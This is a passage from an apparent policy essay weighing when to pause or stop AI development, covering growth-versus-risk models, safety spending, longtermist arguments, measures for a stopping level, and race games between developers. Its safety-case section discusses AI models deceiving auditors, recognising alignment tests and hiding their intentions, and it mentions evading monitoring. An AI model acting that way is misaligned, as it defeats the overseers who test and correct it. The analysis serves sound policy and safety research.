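Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, so the ratio of growth to risk is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, which is below 10, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, they have less urgent uses for their money and would pay more for another year of life, so the value rises. The planner stops running the AI when the value reaches 10.

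How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life rises in step with the natural logarithm of consumption. That logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of *e*^4, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance that humanity survives those 40 years is *e*^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

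The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones says his values for it are "completely made up". If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5 and the planner should never start. If it is 0.5%, the planner should run the AI for 140 years, at a total risk of 50%. A safer technology leads the planner to accept more total risk because it is worth running for much longer.

Economists often assume that well-being levels off faster than this. In one of Jones's versions, well-being equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American is now at 6. Doubling consumption would raise this to 6.5 and a tenfold increase would raise it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth could take anyone past 7. The planner then stops the AI after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer, and accepts a total risk of 4%. If well-being levels off faster still,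 the planner stops it after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

People with different incomes should therefore disagree about when to stop. Under the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average should want the AI to run for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average should want to stop at once. Poor people have the most to gain, provided the growth reaches them. But the people who decide whether to build more capable AI are mostly rich, and by this reasoning they should be more cautious for their own sake than they often are.

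The assumption of 10% annual growth may also be too generous. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over nearly all the slow steps in production and research. The dangers may come sooner, because a system that is superhuman only at software could already help somebody hack a virology laboratory. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones expects rapid progress in AI but only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. If AI added one percentage point to growth, a planner who valued a year of life at six years of consumption should stop unless the yearly risk was below 0.17%. That threshold would be wrong if the first slow decade led to a boom, because stopping would also mean giving up the boom.

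### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In Jones's other model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, which either kills everyone immediately or succeeds. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| What successful AI brings | Nearly logarithmic utility | Utility of 7 − 1/*c* | Utility levels off faster still |
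|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half as many deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth and half as many deaths | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

In the middle column, even unlimited wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1%. Such wealth would raise well-being from 6 to 7, so people who otherwise expected to stay at 6 forever would accept a one-in-seven chance of extinction. But ordinary growth would bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

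Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does, because a longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and another 1% of people die each year, so the future loses 2% of its value a year and is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of life at today's value. With half as many deaths, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. The planner should accept a risk of up to 25% for that gain, even if nobody becomes richer.

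This supports Bostrom's decision to base his case for superintelligence on survival instead of prosperity. It also makes the case depend more on whether less capable AI can find the cures. If expert-level AI had already halved the death rate, and superintelligence would mainly make people richer, the acceptable risk would be much closer to the table's 5% than to its 29%.

Jones admits that his models leave out safety research, and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the work to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

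### Paying for safety

Society can also reduce the risk by spending money on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

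In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending on safety can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of its output on safety in each of the ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

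The 15.8% looks much too high. It would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include only one year's cost for ten years of spending.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that America should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year, on safety, and suggested that a tax on AI chips could fund the research. This proposal is easier to defend. Over ten years it would cost each person about $8,500, so it would have to cut the risk by about 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. In Jones's main example, which counts only people alive now, the spending would cut the risk by only about 0.03 points, so safety work would have to be two and a half times as productive as he assumes there. Including an equal number of future people triples the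 value at stake, which is roughly enough to justify spending the 1%.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

An equal number is a very modest allowance for the future. The *impersonal view* counts the value of all possible future people, including those whose existence depends on what people do now, and there could be an enormous number of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion people from ever living.

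Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who hold the impersonal view should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, even though delay wastes resources. If people could use galaxies for a billion years, a delay of ten million would waste 1% of the total, and so would one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk by a single point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Those who hold a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, as Bostrom did in detail in his 2026 calculations.

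The best delay is far shorter than millions of years, because safety research could remove nearly all of the risk long before then. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year. If 0.8% of people alive now die each year, the simplified waiting rule from the discussion of their interests gives a launch after about 19 years. On the impersonal view, individual deaths matter much less to the timing than the chance that something else wipes out humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, people should wait 39 years, and if it is 0.01%, about 62. Even if nothing else threatened humanity, they should wait only about 180 years, because by then so little risk would remain that further delay would do more harm than good.

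So the impersonal view favours pausing for decades, or perhaps a century or two if safety research is slow, but not stopping for good. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. If settling the galaxies requires superintelligence, a world that never builds it could lose almost as much as one that goes extinct.

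A tiny discount rate would change these conclusions. If each year counted for 0.1% less than the one before, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. Bostrom's figure also assumes that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one, and that a civilisation delayed for millions of years would be as good as one that started sooner. The last assumption is doubtful over millions of years, but it matters much less over the few decades most people would hold AI back.

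Giving weight to future generations can also greatly raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered his discount rate enough, the planner accepted a risk of about 91% in exchange for unlimited wealth and a halved death rate. The lower death rate makes the future about 11 times as valuable, partly because births stay the same and the population keeps growing. In a simpler example, where lives become twice as long and the number of births is fixed, the highest acceptable risk is 50%. Both results assume that people must adopt AI now or never have it. A planner who cared that much about the future would wait if the same cures could come a century later at a lower risk.

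Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that arguments from the size of the future would require governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They say no democracy could adopt that policy, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. That method is a sensible way to decide budgets, but it doesn't settle how long to delay AI. A delay of 39 years might be quite acceptable on the impersonal view. But at the present death rate, about a quarter of the people now alive would die before it ended, and the actual share would be higher because death rates rise as people age.

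### How much of the future's value a good world would capture

Someone might accept all this and still think stopping at AI tools would be good enough. With those tools, people could cure most diseases, end poverty and live freely for a very long time. If such a world had nearly all the value any future could have, there would be little reason to risk it for more.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a future of great abundance might fall far short of the best, because a near-ideal future, or "eutopia", is a narrow target. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. A society that gets 80% of the way on each of five factors, such as freedom and the treatment of animals, would then achieve 0.8^5, or 33%, of the best possible value. If it got only 10% of the way on a sixth, it would achieve about 3%. A society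 could be rich, peaceful and sure of its own goodness while making one enormous moral mistake, as many past societies did.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises this model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing, since every factor lies between zero and one. A society that created vast suffering should have a negative value, and someone mainly worried about that outcome might prefer a modest future to an ambitious one. Multiplying many factors also produces extreme results. With 200 factors, each at 80%, the future would have less than a billionth of a billionth of the best possible value, and almost any effort to improve it would seem more important than preventing extinction.

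The conclusion also depends on whether value has a ceiling. If twice as many happy people are always twice as good, a society that stays on Earth achieves almost none of the possible value. If value levels off, as well-being does in Jones's 7 − 1/*c*, the same society might be close to the best possible. Moorhouse adds in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be bleak. Today's world with all its pain removed might be such a future, and most people would be delighted to live in it and would regard it as enough in itself.

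How much risk a narrow target justifies depends on how much better a future superintelligence would bring than stopping would. If stopping is worth only 1% of the best future and a superintelligence that avoided catastrophe would bring the best, the marginal rule allows a risk of 99%. But a superintelligence built in a hurry could easily miss the target too. If it brought only 2% of the best, the limit would fall to 50%, and if it brought no more than stopping would, no risk would be acceptable.

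Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish between surviving and flourishing, and think humanity may be closer to the maximum on the first. Suppose there is an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value of the best possible future. Removing the remaining risk would raise the expected value by a quarter, but improving the average from 10% to 20% would double it. A hold could therefore be worthwhile even after AI became safe, if people used the time to work out what they wanted from AI.

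The philosopher Toby Ord proposed something similar in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level and keep it there. It would then hold a "long reflection", a period of debate about what kind of future is best, before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill once suggested that the reflection might take a million years. He now proposes aiming for "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

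The order of Ord's steps matters because 300 years of reflection would carry a 26% risk of extinction if other dangers still carried a 0.1% chance of it each year. People may need advanced AI to reduce those dangers. If so, at least some of the technology would have to come before the reflection that was supposed to guide it. Several centuries of debate also might not bring agreement or improve anyone's values. Ord's idea gives a much better reason to avoid locking in one vision of the future than to postpone AI until everyone agrees.

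### Whether a hold could become permanent

A temporary pause on AI development could become permanent. Germany suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and eventually closed all its reactors. Opponents of an indefinite AI pause think the same could happen if developers had to prove their systems safe before resuming. A sufficiently capable system might hide its intentions during any test, so nobody may ever be able to provide the proof. Governments might also be afraid to lift the ban, because chips would have improved in the meantime and capability could jump almost overnight.

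*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly warns that a brief moratorium could harden into a "de facto permaban". Bostrom compares society to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay. The danger is therefore greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, which leaves nowhere for development to continue. If a single government imposes the moratorium, the danger depends on the politics. Officials who adopted it for practical reasons could end it more easily than politicians who came to power by campaigning against AI itself.

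On the impersonal view, the risk that a hold becomes permanent can outweigh a large gain in safety. Suppose a hold would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, and never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. The hold is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 8%. If a world without superintelligence would have a fifth of the value of a successful one, the limit rises only to about 10%.

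Supporters of a pause can reply that a ban would be very hard to make permanent. Future generations could repeal it, whereas extinction is irreversible. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. On the impersonal view, even a thousand-year delay would be a small loss if humanity survived it.

The critics answer that a ban might last if a world government enforced it, using surveillance that grew more intrusive as computing got cheaper. After a few centuries, people might regard the lack of progress as normal. But most governments would probably rather let AI development resume than submit to such a regime, so a pause need not make such a regime much more likely. The critics' two main predictions also partly conflict, because the harder a ban is to enforce, the less likely it is to last forever.

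For people alive now, a long pause is hardly different from a permanent one. Nearly all of them would die before an 80-year ban ended, and if only superintelligence could have saved them, the ban would harm them as much as a permanent one. A long pause is therefore much more worrying on a person-affecting view, unless medicine improves in the meantime. Someone who cares mostly about future generations can accept a long pause more easily, but should be very unwilling to accept one that leaves no way to resume.

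The conditions for ending a hold affect this risk. If developers have to prove that a system is perfectly safe, the hold may never end, but they could in principle meet a requirement to show that the risk is below 1%. Governments could also have the hold expire every five years unless they vote to renew it. That would make a permanent ban less likely, but a single failed vote could end the hold before AI was safe.

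## Whether a stopping level can be defined and measured

A rule that a hold ends once the risk is below 1% works only if somebody can tell when that has happened, and the same is true of a promise to stop at some level of capability. Stopping at a sufficient level requires a measure of capability, a threshold on that measure, and a way to know before training a model that it will not cross the threshold. Finding out after training may be too late, because somebody could already steal the model or lose control of it.

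The main candidates for defining a stopping level are how well a model predicts text, how much computation its training uses, how it scores on tests, and whether its developer can show that it is safe. None of them is yet enough on its own to both define and measure such a level.

### Perplexity

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, the same as four probabilities of 1/4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm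 of perplexity, called *log-perplexity* or *pretraining loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, because good prediction draws on almost everything a model has learned. For example, understanding what a program does helps a model predict its next line. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity still tracks progress after many tests have become obsolete. Developers can also estimate a large model's loss in advance by training smaller ones.

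Interpreting a given loss is much harder. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, the advance from GPT-3.5 to groundbreaking mathematics raised the typical probability of the correct token only from 37% to 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer might therefore forecast its next model's loss quite accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

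Loss has also started to fall much faster. According to an analysis of OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken more than three years at the old rate, but takes little more than five months at the new one. Even if a regulator set a limit with a seemingly comfortable margin, developers could reach it before the next annual review.

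The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, much of the sudden drop in loss is OpenAI catching up. Combined indices of test scores show no matching break in the trend. METR researchers have tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the explanation, a regulator tracking loss in 2026 would have seen an abrupt change that one tracking test scores would have missed.

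### What a limit on loss would leave out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss does not reflect this stage at all. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the figures.

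| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Such a limit could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the most advanced developers' models behave similarly, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace, with a plausible range of 35 to 75% of the present speed. Ivanov is unsure that those models do behave similarly, since developers under a cap would put far more effort into the later stages of training.

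Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Developers could also raise a model's measured perplexity without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they might have more trouble with a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once or split text into tokens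 in an unusual way, because a company could have honest reasons for doing either.

Larsen and his co-authors worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap was in force, and that a company that later broke the cap could apply them all at once. They also find it plausible that later training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They would still welcome a cap on perplexity as part of a wider scheme, because it would provide some extra time and developers could amend it later.

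### Computation used in training

Developers have to plan how many arithmetic operations a training run will use, so they can tell before it starts whether it would exceed a limit on computation. Inspectors can also check how much computation a run uses, as Aguirre's cap and MIRI's draft treaty both assume. Early AI laws relied on measures of computation too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that lawmakers expected more advanced AI to come from ever larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

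That expectation has failed repeatedly since. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining than its predecessor. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far fewer. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of those releases, and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would have allowed runs ten times as large as that threshold.

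Better methods keep lowering the computation a given level of capability requires. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, reaching the same capability took about a 44th as much computation in 2025 as in 2019. A regulator limiting training computation would have had to cut the limit nearly in half every year to hold capability constant. These were small models, so the rate at the frontier may be quite different. The regulator would have to know that rate to set the next limit.

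### Ceilings and floors in test scores

Tests come closer to what people care about, since they can directly measure whether a model can diagnose a patient or break into a computer. But a score depends heavily on how much failure the test allows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent try. It scores about 90% if it gets one try per question. If it gets five tries and needs only one right answer, it scores almost 100%, but if all five have to be right, it scores only 59%. Requiring one right answer shows the best the model can do, while requiring five shows what it can do every time.

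A model may become capable enough to be dangerous well before it is reliable enough to be sufficient. Danger depends mostly on what the model can do at its best. If it writes a working cyberattack in only 2% of attempts, an attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Usefulness depends more on how the model performs at its worst, because a hospital can't ask the same question a hundred times and pick out the right answer unless it already knows the answer. A stopping level based on the benefits people can rely on could therefore be far above the point where serious harm becomes possible.

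Scores can exaggerate usefulness in other ways. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes a standard programming test.

Tests also come late, because a developer can run them only on a model that is at least partly trained. The developer can test versions saved during training and halt if the scores rise too high, but this works only if capability rises gradually enough for someone to notice in time.

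### No single human level

AI models in 2026 solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but they were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments in METR's tests. So a single system can be far more capable than people in one field and less capable in another.

"Stop at human level" is ambiguous when a model's skills are uneven. Suppose a top human expert scores 100 in each field, and a model scores 200 in mathematics, 150 in programming and 70 in judging arguments. The model is above human level by its average score of 140, but below it by its weakest skill. If the weakest skill is the standard, a developer that promised to stop at human level could keep improving the model's mathematics and programming for years without breaking its promise.

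In the AI Futures Project's version of expert level, AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, so a model's weakest skills largely determine when it reaches that level. By then, it might be far better than any human at AI research, the skill MIRI most wants to keep AI from gaining. A standard based on average skill could instead be too strict, since it could forbid a superb mathematics program that is no danger to anyone.

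A more sensible approach is to set separate limits for the few abilities that make AI hard to control. Aguirre proposes autonomy, generality and intelligence, though each needs its own measure. Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last may matter most, but it is very hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic. Even the measured pace of general progress depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's capabilities, looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures, which used programming tasks that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

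### Safety cases or limits on research

Some proposals base the stopping condition on safeguards instead of capability. They require the developer to make a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that a particular model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, the developer must halt until it has dealt with their objections. This approach is appealing because the condition concerns the danger itself, so nobody has to guess which loss or test score indicates that a model is too dangerous.

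*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

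A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to make a convincing case. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceiving them, and they have a test that every honest model passes and half of deceptive models fail. A pass lowers that chance only to 11%. To lower it to 1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of deceptive models. That is hard when models can tell that they are being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 of capability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake.

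Westover also thinks safety cases would stop developers too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before reaching the edge, even if the edge is clearly visible, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026), proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. Companies could use at most 15% of their computing power for capability research, and the rest would go to serving customers or safety research. In the paper's example, a company now uses 64% for capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

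A cap on the share of computing power used for capability research is easier to enforce than a safety case, because auditors only have to find out what the chips are doing, not whether a model can be trusted. Some research would still be hard to classify, since making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable. A percentage cap also allows more capability research as a company buys more chips. If a company's computing power quadrupled, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it had used for capability research before the cap.

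But a cap on research slows progress without setting a level at which it stops. Larsen and Dean acknowledge this and want governments to use the extra year to put something more durable in place. A cap is a good way to gain time while measurement is poor, but it cannot replace a stopping level. Lifland, who also favours the cap, still thinks governments should be able to block particular models, because leaving companies to weigh the risks of their own products would be worse.

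### Who should set the level

Every threshold combines a forecast with a value judgement. Developers have the best information for forecasting what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. But they have no special expertise in judging whether its benefits would justify a 1% risk of catastrophe, and they stand to profit if the answer is yes.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing.

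A regulator could set the level and check that developers kept to it, but at present the regulator would have to rely on numbers the companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two losses fall but not the losses themselves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of text for measuring every company's loss. The political problem may be harder. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says no one knows what pacing means in practice, and predicts that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

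Some experts want to limit public involvement because most voters will never look at a loss curve. KatjaGrace (2026) replies in *Live disagreements with people around me* that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. The second claim is too hasty if Bostrom is even partly right about the deaths a long delay would allow. But those deaths strengthen the case for asking the public, since the people who would bear both the risk and the delay are the ones with a claim to choose between them.

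Voters and legislators could decide how much risk is acceptable and which benefits are urgent, and a regulator could turn those decisions into limits on model loss, computation or research. The regulator would have to keep revising the limits even if those decisions never changed, because better training methods let a model with the same loss, or the same computation, do more each year.

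## Whether one developer can stop while rivals continue

A limit on capability restrains only the developers that accept it. If one developer stops and the others go on, another company will still reach the next level, perhaps a few months later and perhaps with less care. The developer that stopped will have given up its position without making anyone much safer. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race to superintelligence by saying that it would happen even without him.

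Governments hear the same argument about China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose head had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

### Stopping together and racing together

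Suppose two evenly matched developers must each choose whether to stop or continue without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one of them gets in each case, and the same numbers apply to the other.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 6 | −5 |
| Developer continues | 5 | −3 |

A developer that expects its rival to stop should stop too, because stopping together is worth 6 to it and continuing alone is worth 5. Continuing alone would win the race, but the risk makes that victory worth less than a shared stop. A developer that expects its rival to continue should also continue, because racing together is worth −3 and stopping alone is worth −5. Stopping together and racing together are therefore both stable, since neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

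Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both developers prefer to stop together, but stopping is wise only for one that is fairly sure of the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops, a developer should stop when

6*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > 5*q* − 3(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above two-thirds. Having more rivals makes this harder. If there are four, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is 66%, just short of the threshold.

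Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Connor Martin, in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, instead describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. Changing the 5 in the table to a 7 would create one. A developer would then continue even with proof that its rival had stopped, unless it faced a penalty for continuing. But Martin also says that neither company wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". Developers would behave that way in an assurance game, where good evidence that rivals have stopped may be enough to persuade them to stop too.

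### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Which game the players are in depends on how bad they consider catastrophe compared with losing. Roussel and colleagues, including Anthony Aguirre, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower but causes no catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for both states, whichever of them caused it. In a winner-takes-all race, losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 0.

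A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes all, and *s* is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing against a pausing rival improves a state's chance of winning. In the paper's main case *B* is 1.5, which raises an evenly matched state's chance from 50% to 82%.

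For evenly matched states, the threshold is 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6, so catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A similar formula gives the threshold at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. The next table gives both thresholds for evenly matched states.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
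| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice as much technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, they are in an assurance game. If *C* is 5, for example, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state and racing together is worth about −0.33. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.08, and the rival gets −0.43. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the first game, but here a state needs only a 20% chance that its rival will pause for pausing to be the better choice.

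Uncertainty lowers the thresholds because a state that doesn't know what superintelligence requires can't count on winning by briefly speeding up. They also fall if losing is less terrible, as it might be if the winner shared the benefits.

The model shows that self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but it doesn't show that today's governments would gain by pausing. A government that considers a rival's supremacy almost as bad as extinction has a very low *C* and should race. The paper argues that fear of losing control is growing, and cites open letters, polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are evidence of more concern about AI, but not that any government considers a catastrophe several times as bad as losing to a rival.

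A "pause" in the model also differs from stopping as defined earlier, because a state that pauses can still win and, if it does, builds superintelligence without risk. The result therefore supports joint, very careful pacing more directly than it supports a permanent stop, in which nobody wins the prize.

### The size of the lead

A developer with a long lead can be careful and still finish first. The standard model of this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Whether the world avoids disaster depends on the winning team's precautions.

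Suppose full precautions would delay a team by ten months, and two bitter rivals know exactly how far each has got. A team with a four-month lead can take only 40% of full precautions, because if it took more, its rival could win by taking none. In the model, this means a 60% chance of disaster. If the teams minded losing only half as much, the leader could take 80% of full precautions, because its rival would no longer forgo all precautions to win.

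In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state with a large lead may pause alone, which improves its rival's chance of winning. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the follower should join the pause only if *C* is above 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A pausing leader might therefore need export controls or an agreement to hold the follower back.

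Actual leads are short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A single American company that paused alone would be caught sooner than in either case, because its American rivals are closer behind.

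### Checking whether rivals have stopped

Inspections can reassure developers, and they also mean that a developer loses less if it trusts the wrong rival. In the first game, a developer that stops while its rival continues gets −5. If it learned of the cheating within days and resumed work, it would end up close to −3, as if it had never stopped. Stopping would then be the better choice even for a developer with little trust in its rival.

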